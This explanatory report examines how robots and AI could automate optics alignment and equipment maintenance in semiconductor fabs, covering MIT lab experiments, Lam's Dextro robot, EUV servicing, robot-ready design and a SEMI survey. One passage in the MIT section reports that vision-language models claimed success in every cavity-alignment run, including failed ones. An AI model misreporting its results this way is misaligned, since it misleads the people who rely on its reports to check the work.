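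Lithography scanners also adjust their own optics. The patent *Projection system* describes sensors that measure the positions of the optical elements, actuators that move them and a controller that links the two. The mirrors in an EUV scanner absorb roughly a third of the light that hits them, so they warm up and change shape. In *Multi-mirror adaptive optics for control of thermally induced aberrations*, Habets, Scholten and colleagues use linear actuator sensitivities, the same kind of information as in matrix A, to work out how deformable mirrors could reduce the resulting errors. A technician could not make these corrections by hand while the machine was printing wafers.

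### Robots and AI models on the laboratory bench

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has been using a robot arm to automate work in an optics laboratory. This work is more varied than a camera factory's, which repeats one alignment thousands of times, because the laboratory keeps rebuilding its experiments.

In *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (2025), Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues had the arm build a Michelson interferometer, which splits a laser beam in two and recombines it. The arm placed parts to within 0.5 mm and 0.2°. It then picked up a motorized tool with two hex keys, inserted the keys into a mirror mount and turned the mount's screws until the beams overlapped. It blocked one beam at a time to tell them apart.

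Choi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery*, used a robot arm to build a working laser. A person scattered ten components on the table, and the arm put them in place and aligned them. It positioned a lens to within 0.074 mm, better than its rated precision of 0.1 mm, by tracking the beam's movement and correcting the lens. People had already specified the layout and mounted the components in standard housings with magnetic bases and visual markers. The researchers link to videos of two successful builds but give no success rate for the complete job.

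They do give success rates for repairs. In one test, they moved the lens by about a centimetre. In another, they turned four mirror screws by 30° to 60° each, enough to stop the laser working. For the second repair, the system used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from earlier measurements to choose the next setting to try.

*Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) replaced the optimization software with general AI models. The models received camera images and written advice, but no numerical score to maximize. In one task, they adjusted a mirror so that a faint beam overlapped a bright one. In another, they sent a beam around four mirrors, choosing when to adjust a mirror and when to have the robot arm move the camera to one of eight positions.

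| Task | System choosing the adjustments | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the laser after the lens moved | Stored positions and retries | 10 of 10 |
| Restore the laser after the screws turned | Bayesian optimization | 9 of 10 |
| Overlap two beams in a cavity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 10 |
| Overlap two beams in a cavity | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 of 10 |
| Overlap two beams in a cavity | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 of 10 |
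| Guide a beam around four mirrors | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 10 |
| Guide a beam around four mirrors | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 of 10 |

The repairs took about three minutes on average. As with the peg tests, so few trials cannot establish high reliability.

In the four-mirror task, the beam missed the final camera position at the start of every run, so there was nothing to optimize. The general models moved the camera back to the first mirror and worked forwards one mirror at a time. In a simulation of the same task, Bayesian optimization never got past the third mirror, because the score was the same wherever the beam went astray. In the simulated cavity, however, Bayesian optimization reached a more precise final alignment than the AI model. A sensible system would use a general model to find the beam and conventional software to finish the alignment.

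The models were much worse at judging their own work. In the cavity task, all three declared success in every run, including Qwen3-VL's ten failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's one failure with the four mirrors began when it mistook a diffuse red glow for the beam. A toolmaker would need an independent measurement before accepting such an alignment, but an interferometer already provides one.

The MIT group has also made its bench programmable over the internet. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves layouts for users to restore later and rejects moves that would cause a collision. It also lets a person teleoperate the equipment for steps that are easier to do by eye.

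### What is public about EUV optics

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and projection optics for ASML's EUV scanners. The projection optics of a High-NA scanner contain more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tonnes, according to slides from Zeiss (2024).

*High NA EUV optics* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) outlines how Zeiss assembles these optics. The steps include gluing the mirrors, assembling them into modules, joining the modules to a frame, assembling a separate frame for sensors and interferometers, aligning, cleaning and checking for leaks. The slides give a mirror tilt target of less than 0.1 nanoradians. A beam reflected from a mirror tilted by that much would land 0.2 mm off target after travelling 1,000 km. Errors in the mirror's surface have to stay below 30 picometres, about a seventh of the diameter of a silicon atom.

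The MIT experiments were far less precise than this. In the cavity task, a run counted as successful if the motors ended within 500 steps (about an eighth of a turn) of the right setting. On a mount with a 0.25 mm screw pitch and 30 mm between screw and pivot, that is an angle of about one milliradian, ten million times Zeiss's target. The experiments show that AI can carry out an unfamiliar alignment, but meeting Zeiss's target requires far better sensors and actuators.

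Zeiss's *High-NA-EUV lithography* describes a system for measuring mirrors that weighs about 150 tonnes and works in a vacuum chamber of five by ten metres. A patent, *Method for Producing an Optical Imaging System for a Microlithography Apparatus*, describes a reference mirror that engineers can install in different optical systems to check their image quality. Repeated measurements of the same mirror also show whether the measuring instrument has drifted.

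The principle of computing the corrections is publicly known. In *Assembly and alignment of three-aspherical-mirror optics for extreme ultraviolet projection lithography* (2000), Sugisaki, Oshino and colleagues used ray-tracing software to calculate how far to move each adjustable axis, and reached a wavefront error of 3 nanometres.

There is also some public evidence of who does the work. ASML lists opticians alongside technicians and assemblers among its manufacturing staff, and its job advertisements mention alignment. The visitor who toured the Veldhoven factory for EUV Litho in 2019 saw projection optics at various stages of construction in an assembly room.

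Zeiss and ASML have not published which steps people do by hand and which are automatic. There are also no public figures for how many hours it takes to align a set of optics, how many rounds of measurement that involves, or how often technicians have to take a module apart again. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much labour robots could save.

### The last refuge of skilled hands?

Uddin and colleagues describe optics as still "predominantly manual", but the adjustment itself does not depend on skilled hands. The technician's skill lies mainly in reading the instrument and knowing which screw to turn, and the sensitivity matrix captures much of that knowledge. Laboratories still align by hand largely because each set-up is different and motors cost money. Toolmakers face a similar problem with the cost of automating small series.

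The claim is stronger for the jobs around the adjustment, although these are mostly assembly and diagnosis. One such job is handling coated mirrors. High-NA mirrors are large and heavy, so any method needs lifting equipment, and touching the reflective face could ruin a surface that took many rounds of polishing. A robot could guide a hoisted mirror onto its mount, but the limits on contact force and contamination would be the same as in other assembly work.

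Shimming, or fitting thin spacers under a part, combines calculation with handwork. Zeiss's patent application *Method of Assembling a Facet Mirror* (2023) describes how to align a mirror made up of many small facets by measuring where the facets are, calculating where they will send the light, and placing spacers between the mirror and its support to correct the error. A related text, *Method of Assembling a Facet Mirror of an Optical System*, includes a formula for choosing the spacers when a new facet mirror replaces an old one. A computer can do the calculation, but someone still has to insert the right spacers without trapping a particle, which would act as an extra spacer. A robot could probably learn to do this if the designer left enough room for its gripper.

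Drift during bonding is easier to control in mass production, where a camera maker can measure how far the lens moves in the first few hundred modules and offset the alignment by that amount. Vision Systems Design's *Aligning optics* recommends adhesives that shrink little and harden quickly, and PI's *Test, Assembly, and Packaging of Photonic Devices* advertises equipment that tracks the alignment throughout long process steps. A maker of EUV optics has far fewer units to learn from, but actuators in the finished optics can correct some of the drift later.

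Unexplained errors are the hardest to correct automatically, because the sensitivity matrix only covers causes that engineers have thought of. Rosignoli and colleagues found that Rubin's images were blurrier than expected from its separate atmospheric monitor. They suspect imperfect mirror corrections and turbulent air inside the dome, where only 12 of the 34 ventilation louvres were working by May 2026. Moving the mirrors could not remove blur caused by the air.

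AI models are starting to help with this kind of diagnosis. In *QuOptLab*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra a simulated optics laboratory and asked it to measure the thickness of thin films more accurately. In the most successful run, the agent noticed that the remaining errors followed variations in the light's phase across the sample, suspected the base under the film, and added a correction. Together with its earlier changes, this cut the typical error from about 2.7 to 0.26 nanometres. In another run, with high light loss, the agent collected more light but did not correct an error related to the base, which the researchers found only when they analysed the results.

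Finding the cause of an error in a real machine often means changing something physical. For example, if the error remains after a mirror is swapped for Zeiss's reference mirror, it probably comes from somewhere else in the system. An AI model could choose which mirror to swap and interpret the result, but a technician would still have to make the swap.

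## Cleaning process chambers and replacing their parts

In many fabs, technicians replace parts in a plasma etcher about once a month, far more often than they replace a mirror. Wafers have reached the front of chipmaking machines without human help since the early 2000s, but the area behind the machines, where maintenance happens, long had little or no automation, according to Russell Dover of Lam Research in *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics*. Lam began to change this in 2024 with a maintenance robot called Dextro. Preventive maintenance still relies heavily on manual work, according to SEMI, the chip industry's trade association.

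### A manual clean from start to finish

Fabs open an etch chamber when particle counts approach the limit, when a part wears out or when scheduled maintenance is due, as Lam Research's *Servicing a plasma processing system with a robot* (2010) explains. The procedure varies between machines, but the steps follow much the same order.

The chamber first cools while the machine flushes out the hazardous gas by pumping the chamber down and refilling it with nitrogen several times. If each round removes 99.9% of the gas, three rounds leave a billionth of it. In practice more remains, because deposits on the walls slowly release gas. Valves and pumps handle this step, so a robot arm would not improve it.

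The technician then locks off the power and gas supplies, brings the chamber up to atmospheric pressure, disconnects any cables and hoses in the way, and raises the lid. The lid is too heavy for a small robot arm, but a motorized hoist can lift it. The loose cables and hoses are harder for a robot to handle.

The technician next removes parts such as the edge ring and the liners that shield the walls. Deposits can make these parts stick, and the silicon, quartz and ceramic they are made of chip easily. A technician works a stuck liner loose by feel. A robot would need force control to do the same, and probably a different gripper for each part, much as the robot at JET needed a special tool for each type of tile.

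Wiping the chamber walls takes judgement, because hard scrubbing removes more residue but can damage the protective coating underneath, and a cloth that is too dirty spreads residue. A robot would have to recognize when a surface is clean enough, even in corners that its arm hides from the camera. Some residues react with moisture in the air to form acids, so technicians may need breathing equipment.

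According to Lam's patent, human operators sometimes skip steps or clean less thoroughly to get the machine back to the fab sooner, because lost production can cost many thousands of dollars an hour. If the chamber then fails its particle check, someone has to open it again.

The technician then fits new seals and consumable parts. The edge ring needs particular care because the electric field around it steers the ions that etch the outermost chips. If the ring sits too low or off centre, the ions arrive at an angle. In a memory chip with holes 10 micrometres deep and 100 nanometres wide, a tilt of 0.3° moves the bottom of each hole sideways by about 52 nanometres, roughly half the hole's width. A robot has an advantage at this step if the machine has a fixed reference for positioning the ring.

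Tightening the bolts also suits a robot, provided that it can reach them. But the right torque does not guarantee the right clamping force, which is approximately:

F = T/(Kd)

A bolt's clamping force is about T/(Kd), where T is the torque, d is the bolt's diameter, and K is a number that depends mostly on friction. A 6 mm bolt tightened to 10 newton-metres clamps with about 8,300 newtons if K is 0.2, but with only about 5,600 if dry threads raise K to 0.3. The clamping force affects temperature as well as leaks. In a vacuum there is hardly any gas to carry heat between two parts, so most of the heat crosses where the surfaces press together.

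The technician now pumps the chamber down, closes it off and measures how the pressure rises, which helps to tell a leak from trapped moisture. If the pressure rises by 0.1 pascals in each of the first three minutes, there is probably a leak. If it rises by 0.1 pascals in the first minute, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third, trapped moisture is more likely, because the walls release less of it over time. Software can easily tell the two apart, but somebody still has to find the leak.

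Finally, the chamber warms up and the machine runs a plasma to condition the walls, because freshly cleaned surfaces absorb some of the reactive gas and change the etching rate. The wafer-handling robot then loads test wafers, and an engineer intervenes if the results are out of range.

Downtime differs greatly between fabs and processes. The table gives a plausible example for one chamber. All the times are assumed.

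| Step | Hours | Who or what does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cool-down and purge | 1.5 | Machine |
| Opening | 0.5 | Technician |
| Removing parts | 1 | Technician |
| Cleaning the walls | 2 | Technician, or Dextro on some machines |
| Fitting parts and tightening bolts | 1.5 | Technician, or Dextro for some parts and bolts |
| Pump-down and leak check | 3 | Machine |
| Warm-up, conditioning and test wafers | 5 | Machine |
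| Total | 14.5 | |

Handwork takes five hours here, about a third of the downtime. A robot that did all of it twice as fast would save 2.5 hours, or 17%. Avoiding a second clean would save much more, which is why toolmakers stress getting the job right the first time.

### Lam's Dextro

Dextro is a robot arm on a cart. A technician guides the cart to the machine, docks it and operates the arm, which can change end effectors between jobs. Lam's announcement of December 2024, published by Semiconductor Digest, lists three jobs:

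- Dextro installs consumable parts and presses them into place, with "more than two times the accuracy" of a technician.
- It tightens the precision bolts that seal the vacuum, a job with an error rate of up to 5% when people do it.
- It removes the polymer that builds up on the side walls, so technicians don't have to take the lower chamber apart or wear heavy breathing equipment.

Lam Research's Dextro uses a UR5e arm from Universal Robots, which has a reach of 850 mm and a payload of 5 kg (Oitzman, 2024, *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*). The payload includes the end effector as well as the part, so the arm can't lift heavy liners and lids. Docking presumably puts the arm in a known position relative to the chamber, so that it can rely on repeatability instead of absolute accuracy. A Lam patent first filed in March 2005 describes a robot with a docking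 probe that fits into a port on the machine. That robot was also meant to control a hoist that lifted off the top of the chamber, and to work on both halves.

Lam's figures are company claims. The announcement gives the ratio between the technician's and the robot's placement errors, but not the errors themselves. It also doesn't specify whether the 5% refers to bolts or to whole jobs. If technicians got 5% of bolts wrong, 46% of jobs with 12 bolts would include at least one mistake, rather than 5%. A Samsung manager praises Dextro's "error-free maintenance", but that quote also comes from Lam's announcement.

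Lam also advertises "sub-micron precision", which cannot come from the arm alone, because Universal Robots rates the UR5e's repeatability at 0.03 mm, or 30 micrometres. The end effector or the shape of the parts might provide finer positioning, or the phrase may refer to what a sensor can measure. For seating an edge ring, a few hundredths of a millimetre would probably be good enough.

Dover told Oitzman that a job can take Dextro up to 30 minutes, including docking and undocking, and that the same job typically takes two to four times as long by hand. If all three jobs took the full 30 minutes, Dextro would save 1.5 to 4.5 hours per clean, or 10% to 31% of the downtime in the example above.

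Dover also said that one unit could service up to 100 of Lam's Flex chambers once a month. One 30-minute job on each chamber would take 50 hours a month, compared with 100 to 200 hours by hand. Since a technician operates the robot, it would save 50 to 150 hours of labour a month, less than one full-time job. The machine time saved could be worth far more, but only if the job delays the chamber's return to production. At an assumed $2,000 per hour of lost production, it would be worth $100,000 to $300,000 a month.

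The maintenance robot is mounted on a cart because it would be idle for all but an hour or two a month if it were fixed to one chamber. A wafer-handling robot, by contrast, works all day on one machine. Oitzman reports that there is no economic case for a dedicated maintenance robot at each machine.

### How far Dextro has spread

At launch, Dextro worked only on Lam's Flex G and H etchers, which remove insulating materials. *First of Its Kind* (Nimish, 2025), a promotional piece written as an interview with the robot, says Dextro was still limited to the Flex series in June 2025. The piece describes polymer removal as Dextro's most complex task, because deposits build up differently in each chamber. This is plausible, since deposits, unlike bolts, are not always in the same place.

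Dextro has expanded faster since then. By the last quarter of 2025, it supported six types of Lam machine, according to Futurum's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*. In the first quarter of 2026 it supported eight, and Lam introduced a smaller second generation with ten times the computing power, according to the transcript in JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Lam also planned to ship the first Dextro for a deposition machine in the following quarter.

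Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors after the June quarter that the number of maintenance tasks Dextro could automate had doubled since the start of the year. Flash memory fabs had tried the robot first, and it was now spreading to fabs that make DRAM, a computer's working memory. Archer described adoption as rapid but said Lam was in the "very early stages" of a rollout lasting several years, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in fabs. If all of them were suitable and each robot served 100, Lam would need about 1,000 robots.

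People still do a large part of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* notes that Dextro does not replace the technicians, who control it. None of the three original jobs includes disconnecting hoses, opening the chamber, freeing a stuck part, laying a seal in its groove or finding a leak. Archer did not list the newer tasks in his prepared remarks, so they may include some of these steps. Someone also has to bring the cart, supply the right parts and decide what to do when a job fails.

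### Cleaning without opening the chamber

An etcher can remove some deposits with its own plasma. After a wafer or a batch of wafers, the machine runs a cleaning plasma in the empty chamber. Oxygen turns carbon-based polymer into carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, which the pump removes. Fluorine does the same for deposits that contain silicon:

Si + 4F → SiF₄

Silicon tetrafluoride is a gas, so the pump removes it as well. The colour of the plasma's glow depends on which substances are present, and a sensor can follow the light from the reaction products. When that light fades, most of the deposit has gone and the machine can stop cleaning.

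Plasma cleaning works only if the reaction produces a gas. Fluorine turns aluminium from the chamber's parts into aluminium fluoride, a solid that doesn't evaporate at any temperature the chamber can reach. According to Lam's patent, metal atoms make deposits harder to remove, and these deposits eventually flake off and land on wafers. The plasma also barely reaches shaded corners and cold pipes, and each clean slightly wears down the consumable parts. Chambers therefore still need manual cleaning, though plasma cleaning postpones it.

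Worn edge rings are another reason to open a chamber, but some etchers can now exchange them under vacuum. Pins lift the old ring off its seat. The wafer-handling robot slides its blade underneath, carries the ring out through the slot that wafers use and puts it in a storage station. It then brings in a new ring, and the pins lower it onto the seat. In some designs, the pins can also raise a ring slightly as its surface wears, which keeps the electric field level at the wafer's edge and makes the ring last longer.

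This exchange avoids most of the difficulties of the manual job. The chamber stays hot and under vacuum, so it needs no purge, pump-down or leak check, although the fab may still want to run a test wafer. The robot makes the same movements as with a wafer and needs no sense of touch if the seat has sloping edges that centre the ring. But the ring is wider than the wafer, so the slot, blade and storage station must be large enough for it, and an older machine may not have the space.

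A simplified example shows how much these two methods can save. Suppose a chamber runs for 8,400 hours a year, its edge ring lasts 700 hours, deposits become a problem after 1,400 hours, and the next part wears out after 2,800 hours. The shortest of these times determines how often technicians open the chamber.

| Method | Openings per year | Downtime at 14.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 12 | 174 hours |
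| Ring exchange under vacuum | 6 | 87 hours |
| Ring exchange and better plasma cleaning | 3 | 43.5 hours |

The two methods together save about 130 hours a year, minus the short stops for exchanging rings. Dextro's three jobs would save 18 to 54 hours over 12 manual cleans. Where both are possible, a machine that rarely needs manual cleaning therefore saves more time than a robot that helps with the cleaning.

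In 2019 Lam announced that one of its chambers, which cleaned itself and replaced its own worn parts, had run in production for a year without maintenance. This was probably not typical, because when Dover described Dextro's capacity five years later, Dover still used the example of a chamber that needs monthly maintenance.

### Replacing parts in an EUV light source

Deposits also build up in the light source of an EUV scanner. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The collector mirror, a bowl more than half a metre across, faces this plasma directly, so some of the tin lands on it and makes it less reflective.

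Hydrogen flowing through the source slows the damage. It deflects some of the tin, and the plasma splits part of it into single atoms that react with tin on the mirror:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that the pumps can remove, but it breaks down easily and can leave the tin on another surface. Blisters and other damage to the mirror's coating are permanent, so technicians eventually have to replace the collector. A specialist workshop can strip and recoat some used collectors.

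To swap a collector, ASML's service engineers and the fab's own technicians stop the source, flush out the flammable hydrogen and bring the vessel up to atmospheric pressure. They support the old mirror with lifting equipment, draw it out and guide in the new one without touching the coating. After pumping the vessel back down, they check for leaks and restore the alignment.

The droplet generator also needs replacing occasionally, for example when dirt clogs its fine nozzle. Tin melts at 232°C, so the old generator has to cool before technicians can remove it, and the new one has to heat up before it produces droplets. Cameras then track the stream, and motors steer it until the laser hits the droplets reliably. Much of the precision therefore comes from automatic alignment after the swap.

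On early production scanners, a collector swap could stop the machine for more than a day. The doors that ASML had added by 2019 should have shortened this considerably, but current swap times are hard to find. At the NXE:3800E's rate of 220 wafers an hour, an eight-hour stop means up to 1,760 fewer wafer exposures, and a 24-hour stop up to 5,280 fewer.

The collector would suit a robot in some ways, because it has one shape and one route out of the machine, and technicians already move it with lifting equipment. But there are few swaps to automate. A fab with 20 scanners that each needed three new collectors a year would do 60 swaps a year, while 100 etch chambers serviced monthly would need 1,200 cleans. A better guide rail or a quicker connector might save as much time as a robot arm and would be easier to certify for use next to the mirrors.

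### Programmes at Samsung and GlobalFoundries

To prepare for wider use of robots, Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team that will probably target preventive maintenance first, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. Samsung plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and use robots from 2028, as 이 (2026) reports in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. The schedule comes from industry sources, so it may change.

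According to 이, Samsung's fabs still need people to maintain machines, supply parts and look after the building. Samsung was already endorsing the Dextro robot in 2024 but is now starting a broader programme, which suggests that Dextro covers only a small part of the maintenance work.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in early 2027. The company has no fixed list of jobs for it yet. The tests are meant to identify possible uses, determine what integration would require and start training the robot for specific tasks, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (최, 2026) reports that they should also establish the performance and safety conditions for real use. So far, Boston Dynamics has tested Atlas with customers mainly in car manufacturing,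 where cleanliness and brittle parts matter less.

GlobalFoundries has more experience with Spot, the same company's four-legged robot, which it has used at its Vermont fab for more than four years. Spot reads gauges and measures the temperature of pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment. Samantha Garrison, a manager at GlobalFoundries, says on Boston Dynamics' website that fitting permanent sensors to every piece of equipment would cost too much. A walking robot needs only one set. The team set up its first automated inspection round in about half a day.

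Since April 2026, GlobalFoundries' two Spot robots in Singapore have walked nearly 900 kilometres and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, roughly 400 a day, with a success rate of 99% (Evertiq). They work below the cleanroom in the sub-fab, the floor that houses the pumps and other supporting equipment. GlobalFoundries plans to more than double the number of inspections and to use Spot at its plants in New York State and Dresden, Germany.

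### From reading a gauge to repairing a fault

Spot's record is good evidence that a robot can navigate a fab and collect readings for months, but weak evidence about maintenance, because Spot doesn't have to touch anything. If the 99% success rate applies to individual inspections, about 900 failed, or four a day. Those failures are tolerable because the robot can usually read a gauge again on the next round. A robot that failed in 1% of 1,200 chamber cleans a year would fail 12 times, and each failure could break a part or keep a chamber out of production for another day.

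Dextro performs scripted maintenance, so it never has to work out what the job is. Engineers know the machine, the part and the correct result in advance, and they can supply a special end effector and test the sequence thousands of times. Some variation remains, especially in polymer removal.

Open-ended repair starts when the scripted procedure fails. Suppose a chamber fails its leak check after a clean. The technician sprays helium around the lid, the gas connections and the window, one at a time, and watches the leak detector. If it detects no helium, water may be seeping in from a cooling channel inside the wall, where helium sprayed outside cannot reach. The technician then has to drain and dry the channel, fill it with helium and measure again. If the detector responds, the technician may next have to remove a part that nobody had planned to touch.

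A current AI model could suggest most of these tests and interpret the readings. An arm already docked at the chamber could carry out some of them, such as moving the helium nozzle, under the control of software or a distant expert. But draining a cooling channel means loosening fittings behind the chamber. The arm may not be able to reach them and may not have an end effector that can loosen them. Engineers would have to plan for this repair when they design the machine, or leave it to a technician.

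## Designing machines that robots can build and service

A fitting behind an etch chamber may be out of a robot's reach only because the designer expected a technician to loosen it. A person can bend an arm around a pipe, feel for a bolt that is out of sight and catch a washer as it falls. Designers have relied on these abilities for decades, so a job can be very hard for a robot even if none of the movements would be difficult in open space. Engineers can change the machine instead of improving the robot. This works well for jobs they can foresee, but it is expensive for machines that sell in small numbers and slow to reach machines that fabs already own.

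### Features of a robot-ready machine

**Robot-ready design** means shaping a machine so that a robot with ordinary accuracy and a simple gripper can build or service it. Five features matter most:

- **Visible reference marks** allow a camera to measure where the machine is, so the robot depends less on its absolute accuracy.
- **Captive fasteners** stay attached to the part after the robot undoes them, so there are no loose screws to pick up or drop.
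- **Guided connectors** have tapered pins or sloping edges that line up the two halves before the contacts meet.
- **Modules that slide out whole** move the delicate work from inside the machine to a bench.
- **Clear approach paths** leave room for the arm, the gripper and the camera's view.

None of these ideas is new. JET's modules had captive bolts, and ITER's steel parts carry reference marks. These features also help technicians.

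### Redesigning one module

To replace a hypothetical 12 kg power supply behind the side panel of an etcher, a technician first takes out the panel's 12 non-captive screws and lifts it off. The technician then disconnects eight cables and two cooling hoses from the front of the unit, undoes the six bolts, in two sizes, that fix it to the frame, and lifts it out. Removal takes 30 operations, and installing the new unit takes another 30.

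A designer might start with access, because other changes won't help if the robot's arm can't get in. If a panel is held on by 12 screws and has a hose crossing in front of it, the designer could move the hose to one side and replace the panel with a hinged door that has a single latch. Two marks beside the opening would give the robot's camera a reference.

The unit is also too heavy for an arm like Dextro's, which can carry 5 kg, to lift out. But if the unit sits on rails with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the arm can slide it out with a force of about 12 newtons. The robot's cart then needs rails at the same height to receive it.

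The cables and hoses move to the back and end in one plate, which meets a matching plate on the unit as the unit slides in. Engineers call this a blind-mate connector because nobody has to see the contacts to join them. Tapered pins enter first, and the back plate can shift by a millimetre or two to follow them. The hoses need couplings that close when they separate, so that water doesn't drip onto the electronics. If each of the ten connections takes 30 newtons to push together, the plate needs 300 newtons, about six times the weight the arm can carry.

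Two captive bolts of the same size replace the original six and can supply that force. As the robot tightens them, they draw the unit over the last centimetre onto its connectors. The rails and two pins at the back carry the load that the other four bolts carried.

Finally, the designer adds a switch that closes only when the unit is fully in place, and a chip that holds its serial number. The machine's software can then detect a half-seated or wrong unit, which might otherwise go unnoticed until much later.

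Removing the unit now takes five operations: releasing the latch, opening the door, undoing two bolts and sliding the unit out. The whole swap takes ten operations instead of 60. If a robot succeeds at 99% of operations, its chance of completing the swap without a failure rises from 55% to 90%. At 99.9%, it rises from 94% to 99%. The gain is probably larger, because the redesign also removes the operations that robots find hardest, such as pulling off hoses.

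Designing a machine for robots to service has drawbacks. Rails and self-closing couplings take up space, sliding surfaces shed particles, and each extra connector is another part that can fail. Some bolts, such as those around a vacuum cover, have to stay, although they can be captive and all the same size. Someone still has to repair the broken power supply on a bench. A technician could also swap the redesigned unit in a few minutes, which weakens the case for buying a robot.

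### Hubble's planned and unplanned repairs

The Hubble Space Telescope is a good test of how far design for servicing can go. Of the thousands of working spacecraft, only Hubble and the International Space Station were launched with plans for servicing in orbit, according to NASA (2023). Astronauts serviced Hubble, but they had some of the same handicaps as a robot. A pressurized suit restricts how far they can move their arms and what they can see (NASA, *Hubble Space Telescope*, 2020).

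The Hubble Space Telescope's replaceable units range from small fuses to phone-booth-sized instruments weighing more than 318 kg, according to NASA's *HST Servicing Mission 3B*. Most sit behind large doors around the outside of the telescope. Many have captive bolts with the same 7/16-inch head, so one socket fits them all. The telescope also has 31 sockets for foot restraints and 225 feet of handrails.

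NASA originally considered bringing Hubble back to Earth for maintenance about every five years. When it decided to service the telescope in orbit instead, engineers added more parts to the list of replaceable units after their design had matured. Some of these parts have smaller bolts that are not captive, and connectors that are harder to grip. A toolmaker that decides late to use robots would face the same problem.

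The approach worked well for planned replacements. By 2005 astronauts had serviced Hubble four times, and each mission had met all its objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Space Shuttle Servicing of Hubble* (2005).

Repairing Hubble's imaging spectrograph in 2009 was much harder. Engineers had designed the telescope's instruments so that astronauts could replace them in space, but not open them, according to *Repairing the Hubble Space Telescope*. The spectrograph's power supply had failed in 2004, and the faulty circuit board was behind a panel with 111 small screws that could have floated away into the electronics.

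Engineers made a plate to clamp over the panel, with holes wide enough for the tip of a power tool but too narrow for a screw to escape. They also built a smaller, faster power tool because the standard one was too bulky. Mike Massimino, one of the two astronauts, practised until he could remove the screws in 40 minutes, as *Spacewalkers Tackle Daunting Hubble Telescope Repair* reports. To close the opening afterwards, engineers prepared a new panel with two levers instead of 111 screws (NASA, *Space Telescope Imaging Spectrograph Repair*, 2007).

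A handrail with a stripped bolt blocked the plate and delayed the repair. Engineers on the ground quickly worked out a way to bend the handrail until it broke, and Massimino got it off about three hours into the spacewalk, according to NASA's *STS-125 MCC Status Report #13*. A dead battery caused further trouble (*Astronauts Repair Key Hubble Device in Tough Spacewalk* (2009)). The astronauts fixed the spectrograph, but the spacewalk lasted more than eight hours, leaving no time for another job, fitting insulation.

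Preparation can therefore make up for a machine not being designed for servicing, but only if engineers know what to prepare for. The Hubble engineers had a special tool for the 111 screws but no plan for one ordinary bolt. Although Hubble was built for servicing, unforeseen problems had also come up on three of the four earlier servicing missions, according to a National Academies press release reprinted by Universe Today.

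In 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had stopped planning for another shuttle visit, and the agency had begun to study a robotic mission instead. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005) found that the planned robotic mission would be less able than astronauts to respond to unexpected failures. That finding applies to the robots of 2005. A current AI model might well suggest breaking off the handrail, but the robot would still need a tool and an arm strong enough to do it.

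A fab has an easier option than NASA had, because it can call in a technician. Designers can make scheduled jobs suitable for robots and leave unexpected problems to people, as long as people can still reach the parts. A machine tightly packed with sliding modules might suit a robot doing routine work but leave a technician no room to reach in and free a jammed rail.

### What SEMI's survey found

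Maintenance robots need cooperation from more than one toolmaker because a fab contains machines from many companies. SEMI has been trying to organize that cooperation through its Autonomous Fab Working Group, which grew out of a forum in South Korea in February 2024. Cimetrix's *SEMI's Standards Activities in Korea* argues that chipmakers such as Samsung and SK hynix need to play a vital role in the group.

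In 2025 SEMI ran a survey on automating preventive maintenance, and Shim (2025), in *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*, invited chipmakers, equipment suppliers, integrators and other providers worldwide to take part. The survey covered 79 company representatives, including some from Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, between 6 July and 31 August, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. The Korean branch of the working group then wrote a white paper combining the answers with in-depth interviews and a review of technical trends (SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative*).

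On average, respondents expected full automation of PM to take 8.23 years, which would mean late 2033. About half answered ten years, so the rest must have averaged about six and a half. The popularity of a round number suggests that many respondents were making a rough guess. SEMI describes the eight years as a gap between recognizing the need for automation and deploying it, but the figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a gap.

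*Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, a conference keynote by Kim, reports that equipment "not designed for automation" was a major obstacle for 69 of 79 respondents (87.3%). SEMI also reports that more than 97% of component logistics are not designed for robotic handling. For example, a spare part might arrive in a taped bag inside a foam-lined box, which a technician can open in seconds and a robot may not be able to open at all. The 97% figure may be a share of respondents rather than a count of parts, since 77 out of 79 is 97.5%.

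SEMI's white paper sets eight priorities for standards. The examples in the table are illustrations of what each might cover.

| Priority | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot-ready equipment design | Reference marks and captive bolts |
| Universal robot interfaces | One docking port that fits every maker's robot |
| Shared data dictionaries and communication protocols | The same name for the same sensor on every machine |
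| Standard logistics and packaging | Spare parts in trays that a gripper can open |
| Modular equipment design | Units that slide out whole |
| Cleanliness and safety standards | Limits on particles and on the arm's speed near people |
| Links between scheduled and predictive maintenance | A warning of wear that books the robot and orders the part |
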